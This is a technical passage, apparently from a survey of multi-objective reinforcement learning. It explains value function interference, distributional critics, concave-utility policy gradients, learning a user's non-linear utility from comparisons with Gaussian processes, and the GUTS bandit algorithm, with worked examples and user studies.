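MO Q-learning, the algorithm from the previous section that keeps a separate estimate for each objective, makes better use of old experience. With an augmented state, it adds the accrued reward to these estimates before it applies u. Vamplew and colleagues show that this can go wrong even in a problem with one decision. Their user has three objectives, of which the last two are always negative, and

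u(v) = 2v₁ − v₂v₃

The first action yields (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability. Both results are worth 9, so under ESR the action is worth 9. The second action always yields (8, −3, −3), which is worth 7. But Q-learning stores the average result of the first action, (7, −3, −3), which is worth 5, so it chooses the second.

They call this value function interference. In their experiments, all but one of the trials with learning rates of 0.7 or below ended with the wrong action. More training doesn't help, because the average is correct but doesn't contain the information the agent needs. Adding accrued reward to the state doesn't help either, because the uncertainty is about the future.

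Interference can also occur in a deterministic environment. Suppose the agent's first action leads to a state where it can choose between (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1). The user is indifferent between them, and Q-learning usually breaks ties at random, so the estimate for the first action drifts towards the same misleading average. A fixed rule for breaking ties prevented the wrong outcome in almost 30% of all trials, but many failures remained. The researchers suspect that these occur because the agent's choice of best action changes while it is still learning. This form of the problem may be rare, however, because almost every trial succeeded when they made one of the tied options worse by as little as 0.0001 on the first objective.

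Errors in the estimates also do more damage with a non-linear function. If an agent overestimates every option by the same amount, a weighted sum still ranks them correctly, but a threshold can change the ranking completely. In a version of Deep Sea Treasure where the user wants the most treasure within 13 steps, one policy collects 18.5 but takes 14 steps. Adding 2.5 to both objectives of every policy moved that policy from eighth place to first.

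**Distributional critics** deal with interference by predicting the probabilities of different return vectors instead of their average. A critic is the part of an agent that predicts future rewards. In *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks*, Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues lay a grid over the possible return vectors and train a neural network to predict the probability of each point. To choose an action, the agent adds the accrued reward to every point, applies u to each result, and averages the utilities, weighted by the predicted probabilities. In the example above, it would average 9 and 9 to get the correct value of 9. After each step, the agent updates its predictions by combining the reward received with the predicted distribution for the next state.

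Chouaki and colleagues tested this on a task where the agent walks down a branching tree and collects a reward at the end of its path. With two objectives and their product as u, their algorithm scored 0.36 and EUPG scored 0.30, although EUPG had twice as much experience. This is good evidence of efficiency, but the task barely tests for interference, since each path always gives the same reward and gives it only at the end. The grid also grows exponentially with the number of objectives. With 50 points per objective, two objectives need 2,500 points and six need more than 15 billion.

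Röpke and colleagues avoid the grid by training a network to generate sample return vectors. The agent applies u to each sample and then averages the results. They combined this with AlphaZero's tree search. In Deep Sea Treasure, it worked about as well as predicting the final utility directly. In a puzzle game with three objectives, where u was the minimum of the three, one of the two versions they tried did significantly worse than its counterpart that predicts utility directly, and they don't yet know why. An agent that predicts vectors instead of utility can rescore the same predictions when the user's next answer changes its estimate of u.

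### Optimising an average over many episodes

Interference is a problem under ESR. Under SER, u applies to the average return across all episodes. Q-learning can still fail here, even though it stores averages, because it chooses actions separately in each state.

*An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a task called Space Traders. A ship flies from planet A to planet B and back. On each leg it can go directly, indirectly or by teleport, and these differ in speed and in the risk of losing the ship. The user wants the fastest plan that succeeds at least 88% of the time, which is to fly out directly and return indirectly.

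Q-learning found this plan in one of 20 runs. When the researchers gradually reduced the learning rate to make the estimates less noisy, it never found the plan and always settled on the slower one of flying out indirectly and returning directly. Once a ship reaches B, the agent has no record of the risk taken on the way, because the reward for success comes only at the end. The direct route back meets the 88% requirement on its own, so the agent always chooses it. Two direct flights fall short of 88%, so the agent can then satisfy the user only by flying out indirectly. To do better, it would have to account for the ships that never reached B when choosing the route back.

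Ding and colleagues tried three remedies:

- A penalty for losing the ship gave the right plan in all 20 runs, but it stopped working when they added one more state to the outward journey.
- Statistics about all episodes, including those that never reached the current state, also worked in all 20 runs. This method failed when they swapped the time costs of the two legs.
- An agent that chose a complete plan before departure succeeded in all but one run across every version. But the number of plans is |A| to the power of |S|. This task has nine, and one with three actions and ten states would have 59,049.

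The study considers only policies that don't randomise. Where randomising is acceptable, an agent can mix policies found with weights, as explained in the previous section. The researchers recommend policy gradients for future work because they adjust the whole policy at once.

Recent theory has made that approach more attractive for concave functions, where each further gain is worth no more than the last. According to *AETDICE* (2026), the functions people use under SER are typically concave, because they favour balance. The product xy is not concave, but ln x + ln y is, and it ranks all positive averages in the same order. The agent can therefore optimise ln x + ln y instead of xy under SER, but doing so under ESR could change the best policy.

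Let J be the vector of average returns. The chain rule gives the direction in which the agent should change its policy:

∇u(J) = Σₘ (∂u/∂Jₘ) ∇Jₘ

At each update, the agent uses a weighted sum whose weights are the slopes of u at the current average, so the weights change as the average changes. With u = xy and an average of (2, 6), the slopes are 6 and 2, so the agent gives the first objective three times the weight of the second.

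But the agent doesn't know J and has to estimate it from a limited number of episodes. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2026) shows that this creates a systematic error even when the estimate of J is right on average. For example, the slope of ln x is 1/x. If episodes return 1 or 3 with equal probability, the true average is 2 and the correct slope is 0.5. But an agent that estimates the slope from single episodes gets 1 or ⅓, which average to 0.67.

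Earlier policy gradient methods reduced this error by running many episodes for every update, and they needed on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples to get within ε of the best policy. Ganesh and Aggarwal prove that on the order of 1/ε² samples are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is the best possible rate and the same as for ordinary reinforcement learning. Halving the permitted error therefore takes about four times as many samples, rather than 16 times as many.

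Their method randomly varies the number of episodes in each update. The agent in effect tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes q tosses, it runs 2^q episodes, or just one if 2^q is above a cap. It estimates the slopes from all of these episodes and again from the first half, multiplies the difference by 2^q, and adds the result to the estimate from the first episode alone. Large batches are rare, but their corrections get more weight, so on average the result equals the estimate from the largest batch allowed. For ε = 0.01, the proof sets the cap at 10,000 episodes, but the agent needs only about 13 per update on average to estimate the slopes. The tradeoff is that individual estimates are noisier.

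If the slopes of u change smoothly enough, a simpler method with ordinary batches achieves the same rate. Both results require u to have well-behaved slopes, which rules out a strict threshold or the minimum of the objectives. Functions such as ln x + ln y qualify only if every average return stays safely above zero. The policy network must also be flexible enough to represent a near-optimal policy. The theorem concerns SER, so it guarantees nothing for a user who cares about each episode.

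### Rewards after deployment

An ordinary agent needs rewards only while it is learning, and after that it can act on the state alone. Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent with an augmented state still needs rewards after it stops learning, because it has to keep updating its accrued reward.

An agent can still receive its rewards after training in a video game or in online trading, but this is harder for robots. Researchers have trained robots to fold clothes and handle fluids using thermal cameras, motion capture and accelerometers to measure the robots' performance. They can remove this equipment after training if there is a single objective, but a robot with a non-linear u may still need it. A broken sensor could then leave the robot unable to follow its policy, even though it can see its surroundings clearly. The same problem arises when an agent trains in a simulator that calculates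 rewards from quantities nobody can measure in the real world.

Vamplew and Foale propose that the agent learn to predict its rewards during training and use the predictions afterwards. This is easier than learning rewards from human preferences, because the agent has seen the true reward for every step it took. However, the predictions are averages, which can be a serious limitation under ESR. In the two-step problem, the model would predict (2, 2) for the first reward, so the agent wouldn't know which objective to increase next. With u = xy, it would score 8, while an agent that sees its rewards would score 16.

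They then add a safe alternative that always gives a total of (3, 3), which is worth 9. An agent should take this option if it can't see its rewards and ignore it otherwise. So the designer needs to know before training whether the agent will be able to see its rewards later. If it won't, Vamplew and Foale advise training the policy on the predicted rewards from the start, so that it learns to choose the safe option.

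## How do a user's comparisons become an estimate of a non-linear function?

An agent can start with many possible scalarisation functions, ask the user to compare outcomes, and give more probability to the functions that fit the answers. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf et al., 2018) does this with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The agent has already computed a coverage set and the average returns of each policy in it, so it only has to find the policy this user likes best. Because the user compares averages, the agent learns the function required for SER.

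### Why not ask for scores?

People find it hard to express preferences as numbers. Few could say how much they like a film on a scale from 0 to 1, but most could say which of two films they prefer. Scores also change with a person's mood, which even the weather may affect. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (Brochu, Cora and de Freitas, 2010) adds that people's scales drift as they rate more items and that the first few items influence later ratings too much.

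Each comparison gives the agent little information. If a user prefers (0.4, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.1), the agent doesn't learn by how much. Other researchers have let users state the strength of a preference, but Zintgraf and colleagues decided against this because they thought the agent was too likely to misinterpret the answers.

### The noisy comparison

Users sometimes make mistakes. The model therefore assumes that a user who compares outcomes a and b sees each utility with a random error, and prefers a if

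u(a) + εₐ > u(b) + ε_b

The two errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Their difference has a standard deviation of √2σ, so the probability that the user prefers a is

P(a ≻ b) = Φ((u(a) − u(b)) / √2σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This formula is the probit likelihood, which Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani combined with Gaussian processes in 2005. It gives a probability of one half when the options are equally good and approaches 1 as the gap between them grows.

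Suppose an agent's prior gives probability 0.5 to each of two functions for the user in the five-option example, (x + y)/2 and 6.25xy. The user says they prefer (0.4, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.1), and σ is 0.2.

| | (x + y)/2 | 6.25xy |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 1 |
| Utility of (0.9, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.5625 |
| Difference | −0.1 | 0.4375 |
| Difference divided by √2 × 0.2 | −0.35 | 1.55 |
| Probability of this answer | 0.36 | 0.94 |

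By Bayes' rule, the agent's belief in 6.25xy rises from 0.5 to

0.5 × 0.94 / (0.5 × 0.94 + 0.5 × 0.36) = 0.72

A second independent answer of the same kind raises the probability of 6.25xy to about 0.87. If the user then gives the opposite answer, it falls to 0.39. The drop is large because 6.25xy gives the opposite answer a probability of only 6%, compared with 64% for (x + y)/2. The model can therefore handle contradictory answers, but one mistaken answer can cancel out several good ones.

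The result depends heavily on σ. The first answer alone would raise the belief to 0.93 if σ were 0.05, but only to 0.57 if σ were 1. The agent can estimate σ from the answers, but it needs enough of them to measure how often the user is inconsistent.

The errors may also not be independent, because a user who misjudges an option once may misjudge it in the same way every time. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, simulated a person making 80 comparisons among 16 room temperatures, with one fixed error for each temperature. The probit model, which treated the 80 comparisons as independent, fitted the errors as if they were real preferences and underestimated the uncertainty in the result. A model with a shared error for each temperature avoided this.

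### From two functions to infinitely many

If the user's real function is neither of the two candidates, the agent will settle on whichever is less wrong. A Gaussian process avoids this by allowing a whole range of functions. It treats the utilities of any set of outcomes as jointly normal, and it has two parts: a mean function m(v), which is the agent's best guess before it asks anything, and a kernel k(v, v′), which describes how closely the utilities of two outcomes are related. Zintgraf and colleagues use the squared exponential kernel, which in its simplest form is

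k(v, v′) = exp(−‖v − v′‖² / 2ℓ²)

The kernel k is 1 for identical outcomes and approaches 0 as the distance between outcomes grows, at a rate set by the length scale ℓ. With ℓ = 0.3, for example, k is 0.57 between (0.4, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7), but only 0.15 between (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1).

Suppose the mean function is zero everywhere and the user has answered one question, preferring a to b. The new average utility of any outcome v is then

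E[u(v)] = √(2/π) × (k(v, a) − k(v, b)) / √(2 − 2k(a, b) + 2σ²)

For the answer above, with σ = 0.2, this gives 0.51 for (0.4, 0.4) and −0.51 for (0.9, 0.1). The user has never seen (0.3, 0.7), but it gets 0.33 because it is close to the outcome they preferred. The agent is still very uncertain, as the standard deviation at (0.4, 0.4) has only fallen from 1 to 0.86.

The choice of kernel is also an assumption about the user. With the squared exponential kernel, utility is expected to change smoothly, so the estimate blurs sharp thresholds, such as a minimum level of comfort. A shorter length scale allows steeper changes, but each answer then reveals less about other outcomes. Researchers usually choose the length scale that makes the observed answers most probable, but this is difficult to do reliably with only a few answers. Even with a suitable kernel, the agent may need many comparisons.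 Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated a person with a different favourite room temperature for each of three activities. Under their model, it was still unclear after 19 comparisons whether the person preferred 20°C to 18°C, but almost certain after 40.

That example had only one dimension, and the problem gets harder as the number of objectives grows. If two outcomes differ by 0.2 in every objective and ℓ = 0.3, k is 0.64 with two objectives but 0.09 with 11, where the agent learns almost nothing about one outcome from an answer about the other. The agent can partly compensate by using a different length scale for each objective, which lets it learn that some objectives hardly matter to the user, but it has to learn those length scales from the same few answers.

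Computing time is less of a concern. It grows with the cube of the amount of data, so twice as many comparisons take about eight times as long to process. But most users would tire of making comparisons well before this became a problem.

### The Laplace approximation

If users gave numerical scores with normal errors, the updated distribution would be another Gaussian process with an exact formula. Comparisons don't have this convenient property, so Zintgraf and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which Brochu and colleagues describe in detail:

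1. The agent collects the unknown utilities of all the outcomes it has asked about in a vector **u**. Apart from a constant, the log of their probability given the answers is −½**u**ᵀK⁻¹**u** + Σᵢ log Φ(zᵢ). K is the table of kernel values for every pair of outcomes. For each answer, zᵢ is the utility of the preferred option minus that of the other, divided by √2σ.
2. It searches for the **u** that makes this expression as large as possible. The first term penalises functions that the kernel makes unlikely, and the second penalises functions that disagree with the answers. There is only one peak, so the search can't get stuck on a lower one.
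3. It measures how sharply the expression curves at the peak, and replaces the true distribution with a normal distribution that has the same peak and curvature.
4. It uses the kernel to extend the estimate to outcomes it hasn't asked about.

The true distribution is lopsided, however. If a user prefers a to b, b is unlikely to be much better than a, but a could be slightly or far better than b. In the example with one answer, the true average utility of (0.4, 0.4) is 0.51, but the peak is at only 0.25. Benavoli and Azzimonti recommend drawing samples from the exact distribution, which is more accurate. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) kept the Laplace approximation because the user is waiting for the next question. The approximation's error does not change the order of the options in this example, but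 it can affect which question the agent asks next, since that depends on how uncertain the agent is.

### Choosing the next question

The agent only needs to find the user's favourite option, so it doesn't have to learn the whole function equally well. Zintgraf and colleagues choose the next option by **expected improvement**. Let μ⁺ be the estimated utility of the best option so far, and let μ and s be the mean and standard deviation of the estimate for a new option. The expected improvement is

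EI = (μ − μ⁺)Φ(Z) + sφ(Z), where Z = (μ − μ⁺)/s

and φ is the standard normal density. This is the average amount by which the new option would beat the current best, if a worse option counts as zero.

Suppose the best option so far has an estimated utility of 0.5. One new option has an estimate of 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and another has an estimate of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Their expected improvements are 0.004 and 0.076. The agent should ask about the option with the lower estimate, because its utility is much more likely to be well above 0.5.

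Brochu and colleagues tested expected improvement with five people, who had to find a given image among 38 pictures of different materials by repeatedly choosing which of two pictures looked more like it. They needed 8.6 rounds on average with expected improvement, 18.4 when the program chose the new picture at random, and 17.9 when it chose the one it was most uncertain about. The advantage is clear, but the task was easier than working out what one wants, because the participants could see the target on the screen.

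Expected improvement selects one new option to compare with the current favourite. Lin and colleagues select both options together, by maximising the expected utility of the better one:

E[max(u(a), u(b))]

They prove that if the user makes no mistakes, this question also improves the agent's next recommendation the most on average. In simulations with three to nine objectives and users who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, choosing questions this way did at least as well as every alternative they tried.

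The agent also has to decide whether to ask about outcomes it can't deliver. Zintgraf and colleagues show users only options from the coverage set, because impossible options could bias users, raise false hopes and waste questions. Lin and colleagues' simulations partly support this. When their algorithm could ask about any combination of scores within the range of each objective, it used too many questions on combinations that no design could achieve, and made worse recommendations as a result. It did better when it asked about hypothetical outcomes that were probably achievable.

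However, *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (Wang, Branke and Poloczek, 2025) found that a stricter rule, which allowed only outcomes the system had already observed, made the Gaussian process perform worse. This loss is probably smaller for an agent with a complete coverage set, since it can choose from the whole front instead of a few tested designs.

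### Using monotonicity

Nothing in the model so far requires the estimate to rise when every objective improves. After the single answer in the example, the agent's estimate is 0.29 for (0.6, 0.6) and 0.51 for (0.4, 0.4), although (0.6, 0.6) is better in both objectives. The agent can't correct this by asking more questions about the Pareto front, because no option on the front is better than another in every objective.

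Zintgraf and colleagues propose two remedies. One is a **linear prior mean**, which replaces the initial guess of zero with an equally weighted sum of the objectives. The agent can still learn a non-linear function, because the user's answers can move the estimate away from that guess. With m(x, y) = (x + y)/2, the estimate rises to 0.91 for (0.6, 0.6) and to 0.94 for (0.4, 0.4), so the two points are still ranked in the wrong order.

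The other is to add **virtual comparisons**, which the user never sees. Each time the agent asks about an option, it also records that the option is better than the worst conceivable point and worse than the best. The worst point combines the lowest values of all the objectives and the best combines the highest, so in the five-option example they are (0, 0) and (0.9, 0.9).

In simulations with five objectives, both remedies helped the agent find good options sooner. But an agent that kept the linear mean throughout eventually did worse than one that started from zero, because the guess of equal weights kept biasing its estimate. The agent did best when it dropped the linear mean after five queries and kept adding virtual comparisons. The researchers chose five by hand and say they would like a more principled rule for when to switch.

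Neither remedy guarantees a monotone estimate. Virtual comparisons rank every option between the worst point and the best, but the estimate can still rise and fall between those two points. The probit model also allows for the possibility that any comparison, including a virtual one, could be wrong.

Later researchers have tried to build monotonicity into the model more directly. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) adds monotonicity information to the Gaussian process itself. Wang and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with eight small neural networks with only positive weights, and measure uncertainty by how much the networks disagree. They tested this on six simulated problems with two to nine objectives. The networks beat the Gaussian process on all six, including one where utility was a product of nine terms, and lost only to a linear model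 when the user's function was linear.

Monotonicity explains only part of that result, because the networks still beat the Gaussian process without the monotonicity constraint. The method also doesn't strictly guarantee monotonicity. Positive weights guarantee it only if each unit's output never falls as its input rises, and the units in the experiments use the Swish function, which dips slightly for negative inputs. Gaussian processes are still used, for example in *User Preference Meets Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2025).

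A monotone model is also wrong for some quantities. Lin and colleagues mention a material that should be neither too stiff nor too flexible. To use a monotone model, a designer would have to know the ideal stiffness in advance and define the objective as closeness to it.

### Pairs, rankings and clusters

Zintgraf and colleagues compare four types of query. In each of them, the agent introduces one new option at a time:

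- **Pairwise comparison:** the user compares the new option with the winner of the previous round.
- **Full ranking:** the user inserts the new option into an ordered list of all the options so far.
- **Clustering:** the user picks the best option and sorts the rest into groups, such as good and bad.
- **Top-rank:** the user ranks the best few options and leaves the rest in one group.

Suppose the user has seen seven options, which form 21 pairs. For clustering, assume the user sorts them into one best option, two good ones and four bad ones. For top-rank, assume the user ranks the top three.

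| Query type | Comparisons the agent records | Pairs whose order it can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 6 | 6 to 21 |
| Full ranking | 6 | 21 |
| Clustering | 10 | 14 |
| Top-rank | 6 | 15 |

Pairwise comparison gives the least information when the first option beats all the others, because the agent then learns nothing about how the others compare. A full ranking always shows the user's preference within every pair, although the agent records only the six adjacent pairs.

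But a ranking takes more effort. To place a seventh option in a list of six, the user may have to make three mental comparisons. The recorded pairs also aren't independent, because every option except the first and last appears in two of them, and misjudging that option affects both. The simple probit formula assumes they are independent, which can make the agent overconfident in the way Benavoli and Azzimonti describe.

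Users can rearrange a ranking or clustering at any time, so their answers may contradict earlier ones. Zintgraf and colleagues keep both answers, and found no significant difference when they removed the contradictions instead. Keeping both is reasonable if the contradictions are random mistakes, but Benavoli and Azzimonti discuss two other causes. First, the options may be too similar for the user to tell apart, in which case the agent could allow the answer "no noticeable difference" and take it to mean that the utilities differ by less than some threshold. Second, the user may be judging by several standards at once, such as which temperature is best for relaxing and which is best for exercise, in which case no single function will fit all the answers.

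Drago and colleagues let users say that two outcomes are incomparable, but they prove that this makes learning harder. With several objectives, no model that meets their requirements has the shape that guarantees a single best fit, so an algorithm may settle on a poor estimate even with plenty of data.

### Simulated users

To measure how close the agent gets to the best option, Zintgraf and colleagues needed users whose functions they knew. They gave each simulated user a function of the form

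u(v) = w₁f₁(v₁) + … + w_d f_d(v_d)

where each fᵢ is a randomly chosen increasing curve, either a cubic or a series of smooth steps. They ran each query type 100 times with five objectives and two levels of noise, σ = 0.01 and σ = 0.1.

Pairwise comparison did worst. With full ranking, clustering or top-rank, the agent found good options in fewer queries and ended with better ones, especially when there was a lot of noise. Full ranking generally did best, but at the higher noise level it was not significantly better than clustering or top-rank. The researchers think knowing more about mediocre options helps the agent estimate the whole function better, and so choose what to show next.

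The results favour ranking because they count queries rather than effort. The functions are non-linear, but they add up a separate value for each objective, so a gain in speed is worth the same however uncomfortable the ride is. They can't represent a passenger who doesn't care about speed until the ride is comfortable enough, or the user with u = 6.25xy.

### Job offers

The researchers then recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants had to find a good job among 50 invented offers, which differed in salary, length of probation and days per week of working from home. They answered on behalf of a fictional person whose preferences they had read, spending one minute each on pairwise comparison, ranking and clustering.

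In that minute, they answered about 15 pairwise queries on average, but only 8 to 10 ranking or clustering queries. All three types led to similarly good jobs, so ranking didn't show the advantage it had in the simulations. Most participants found the effort acceptable for every type, although slightly more complained about ranking. They most often felt that the program understood their preferences when it used pairwise comparison. But when they ranked the three types as decision-making tools, they most often put ranking first, and clustering was the least popular. The researchers suggest that people like ranking because it gives them more control and lets them see how a new option compares with earlier ones.

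The researchers could score the results because they had written the fictional person's utility function themselves. But because the study used a fictional person, it provides little evidence about how consistent people are when they answer for themselves, or whether a Gaussian process can represent what they want.

### Traffic lights in Amsterdam

For a test with real preferences, Zintgraf and colleagues worked with the city of Amsterdam, which uses simulation software to plan traffic control at busy junctions. They simulated two hours of rush hour in one of the city's busiest areas with 256 different settings, and averaged ten runs of each. The 11 objectives covered delays and queue lengths for different directions and types of traffic. After they removed every setting dominated by another, 75 were left.

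Two traffic experts from the city used both pairwise comparison and ranking to look for the best setting, and stopped when they were satisfied.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Started with | Pairwise | Ranking |
| Pairwise queries | 22 | 20 |
| Ranking queries | 8 | 12 |
| Time on pairwise | 4 min 6 s | 2 min 37 s |
| Time on ranking | 1 min 43 s | 6 min 14 s |

Both experts preferred ranking because it made the settings easier to compare, and both needed about half as many queries with it. But ranking wasn't consistently faster. Each expert spent longer on whichever query type came first, probably because they were still getting to know the settings.

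Both experts chose the same setting when ranking but different ones when comparing pairs, so at least one of them ended up with two different "best" settings within about ten minutes. This could mean that ranking is more reliable, but two people are too few to tell, and nobody knows which setting either expert would have chosen after studying all 75. The experts said the tool was useful and were satisfied after at most 22 queries. That is far too few to learn a function of 11 objectives, but it may be enough to find an acceptable setting among the 75.

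## Can an agent learn about its environment and its user at the same time?

The Amsterdam researchers simulated every traffic setting before they asked the experts anything, but some agents can't wait that long. Roijers and colleagues give the example of an ambulance service that wants fast responses, low fuel costs and less stress for its drivers. The service may have to try out deployment strategies on real emergencies, where every poor choice does harm. Its agent has to learn what each strategy achieves and what the user wants at the same time. This works in simulations with up to 20 options, even when the user's function is not a weighted sum.

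### Bandits with several objectives

Most of the evidence comes from multi-objective multi-armed bandits, such as the five-option example, where each option is called an arm. Each pull of arm a gives a random reward vector with mean μₐ, which the agent doesn't know at the start. A pull doesn't affect later pulls, so the agent only has to learn which arm is best.

Researchers measure success by user regret, which over T pulls is

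E[ Σₜ ( u(μ*) − u(μₐ₍ₜ₎) ) ]

where a(t) is the arm the agent pulls in round t and μ* is the average of the arm this user likes best. In the five-option example, each pull of an extreme adds 0.4375 and each pull of a dominated arm adds 1. If the agent never learns, regret grows in a straight line. If it learns, the curve flattens out.

This formula applies u to each arm's average separately, so it does not count any benefit from mixing arms. An agent that alternates between the two extremes loses 0.4375 per pull by this measure, although its overall average of (0.5, 0.5) would be worth more than the best single arm under SER. The formula also does not account for how much individual results vary, which matters under ESR.

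With a single objective, a standard method is Thompson sampling. The agent keeps a probability distribution for each arm's average reward, draws one value from each distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. An arm the agent knows little about will sometimes get a high draw, so the agent keeps trying it until the evidence shows that another arm is better.

With several objectives, the draws are vectors, and the agent needs u to determine which is highest. One solution is to show the vectors to the user. *Estimating Quality in Multi-Objective Bandits Optimization* (2017) points out that an expert could pick a favourite from the estimates without giving a number. However, the user would have to choose before every pull. The paper also proves bounds on the regret of Thompson sampling for three families of preference functions.

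Interactive Thompson Sampling (ITS), also from 2017, asks the user fewer questions because it learns to predict the answers. It assumes that u is a weighted sum. Hayes and colleagues explain that it estimates the weights by Bayesian logistic regression and uses its uncertainty about them to decide what to ask. When u is a weighted sum, ITS needs about as many pulls as ordinary Thompson sampling with a single objective. It fails for the user with u = 6.25xy, as explained earlier.

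### How GUTS works

Gaussian-process Utility Thompson Sampling (GUTS) replaces the weights with a Gaussian process, so it can learn functions of any smooth shape. In the 2018 version, the agent does the following in every round:

1. It draws a plausible average for every arm from its current beliefs, and then does so again, which gives two complete sets.
2. It removes from each set every arm that another arm in the same set dominates. In the five-option example, this usually removes (0, 0.8) and (0.8, 0).
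3. It draws two utility functions from the Gaussian process.
4. It finds the best arm in set 1 according to function 1, and the best arm in set 2 according to function 2. Suppose these are the balanced arm, drawn as (0.43, 0.38), and an extreme, drawn as (0.08, 0.92).
5. It decides whether to ask the user which of these two vectors is better.
6. Whether or not it asked, it pulls the arm it chose from set 1 and records the reward.

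In step 1, if the rewards are normally distributed, the agent's belief about an arm after n pulls centres on

(κ₀μ₀ + n r̄) / (κ₀ + n)

where r̄ is the average reward so far, μ₀ is the initial guess and κ₀ is the number of pulls that guess counts for. The draws move closer to r̄ as n grows. In step 3, the agent doesn't have to construct a whole function. It only needs utilities for the vectors that are left, and it can draw those directly.

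The agent asks its question in step 5 only if four conditions hold:

- The two arms are different. If both draws favour the same arm, the answer is unlikely to affect what the agent does next. This also makes questions rarer over time, because the draws disagree less often as the agent learns.
- Neither vector dominates the other, since the agent would already know the answer.
- Enough pulls have passed since the last question. With a "cool-down" of 3, for instance, the user gets at most one question every four pulls.
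- The rewards show a real difference between the arms.

The last condition uses Hotelling's test, which extends the familiar t-test to vectors. If the agent has pulled the two arms n₁ and n₂ times, with average rewards r̄₁ and r̄₂, the test computes

T² = (n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) (r̄₁ − r̄₂)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r̄₁ − r̄₂)

where S describes how much the rewards vary within each arm. A large T² means that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The agent asks only if a difference this large would occur less than 1% of the time between identical arms. The test assumes normally distributed rewards. Roijers and colleagues suggest a different test for other rewards, or none at all, which would mean some unnecessary questions at the beginning.

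The user compares vectors the agent has sampled, which may differ considerably from the arms' actual rewards. The user's answer is still evidence about u, but it may concern an outcome that no arm can produce. Zintgraf and colleagues avoided such questions by showing only options from the coverage set, but here the agent doesn't know that set yet.

Removing dominated arms is a substitute for a monotone model. Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues say in *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits with Gaussian Process Utility Models* (2021) that the existing ways to make a Gaussian process roughly monotone didn't work directly with the probit model of comparisons. This may no longer be an obstacle, because *Conditioning Gaussian Processes on Almost Anything* (2026) adds monotonicity to a Gaussian process that learns from comparisons. The resulting model beat the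 ordinary Gaussian process on the six simulated problems that Wang and colleagues used, and often matched their neural networks. With a fully monotone model, the agent would have little need to remove dominated arms separately.

In the 2021 version of GUTS, step 1 changes so that the agent draws only one set of averages and applies both utility functions to it. Any disagreement about which arm to pick must then come from uncertainty about u. With two sets, the agent could pick different arms just because it was unsure about the rewards, which the user can't help with. The agent also no longer has to check whether one vector dominates the other, because both come from a set without dominated arms. On the five-option problem, this change left regret the same and significantly reduced the number of questions.

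### How well GUTS does

In all of the GUTS experiments, a computer program with a known function simulates the user. The experiments compare GUTS with "cheat-TS", a version of Thompson sampling that is given the user's true function, u, from the start. The difference between them shows how much performance GUTS loses by having to learn u from the user's comparisons.

On the five-arm problem, GUTS without a cool-down had almost the same regret as cheat-TS. With a cool-down of up to three pulls, it learned more slowly, but its regret still flattened out. Hotelling's test made little difference because the rewards vary so little that the agent can tell the arms apart almost immediately.

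The 2021 paper adds a noisier problem from organic farming, in which the agent tries to attract two species of insect that eat pests. The arms have the same averages as before, but the rewards are now counts that follow a Poisson distribution, so an average of 0.4 has a variance of 0.4 instead of 0.005. The utility function is the smaller of the two averages. GUTS again learned the right arm and asked fewer questions than ITS, even without a cool-down.

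User regret also doesn't account for how outcomes vary between occasions. In the farming problem, it values the arm with averages of (0.4, 0.4) at 0.4. But if a farmer cared about the smaller count on each occasion, that arm would be worth only about 0.11, because at least one species would be missing from most counts. It would still be the best arm, since the extremes would be worth about 0.06, but in other problems the order could change. Roijers and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on averages and plan to develop others.

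For a broader test, the researchers generated random bandits with two objectives and 20 arms, and gave the simulated users random cubic functions. The table shows how much more regret GUTS had than cheat-TS after 500 pulls, and how many questions it asked compared with GUTS without a cool-down.

| Cool-down | Extra regret, 2018 | Questions, 2018 | Extra regret, 2021 | Questions, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
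| None | 16.9% | 100% | not reported | 100% |
| 5 pulls | 29.8% | 42.8% | 18.6% | 78.9% |
| 10 pulls | 36.0% | 25.9% | 25.3% | 64.1% |
| 20 pulls | 41.2% | 14.6% | 38.8% | 45.4% |

The 2021 results are more reliable because they average over 30 random bandits instead of five. They also include a longer run, in which GUTS without a cool-down had only 5.8% more regret than cheat-TS after 1,500 pulls. A cool-down saves a smaller share of the questions in the 2021 results, perhaps because the revised algorithm already asks fewer unnecessary ones.

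In both sets of results, a longer cool-down reduces the number of questions by a larger percentage than it increases regret. The researchers suggest this is because the agent learns more about the arms between questions, so it chooses each question better.

The percentages don't show how many questions a person would have to answer. A cool-down of 20 allows at most 23 questions in 500 pulls. If the 2018 percentages refer to those 500 pulls, GUTS asked up to about 160 questions without a cool-down. The traffic experts in Amsterdam stopped after at most 22 questions, so the results with long cool-downs are probably the most relevant to real users.

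On the random bandits in 2018, GUTS consistently asked slightly fewer questions with Hotelling's test, and its regret was no worse. The problem was harder with more objectives. With four or six, the regret of GUTS still flattened out, but less, and GUTS fell further behind cheat-TS. Some of this difficulty was unrelated to learning u, because the results of cheat-TS also varied widely with six objectives. In several runs, the user's function was steeper around a worse arm than around the best one, so a small error in the estimated rewards had a large effect on the estimated utility.

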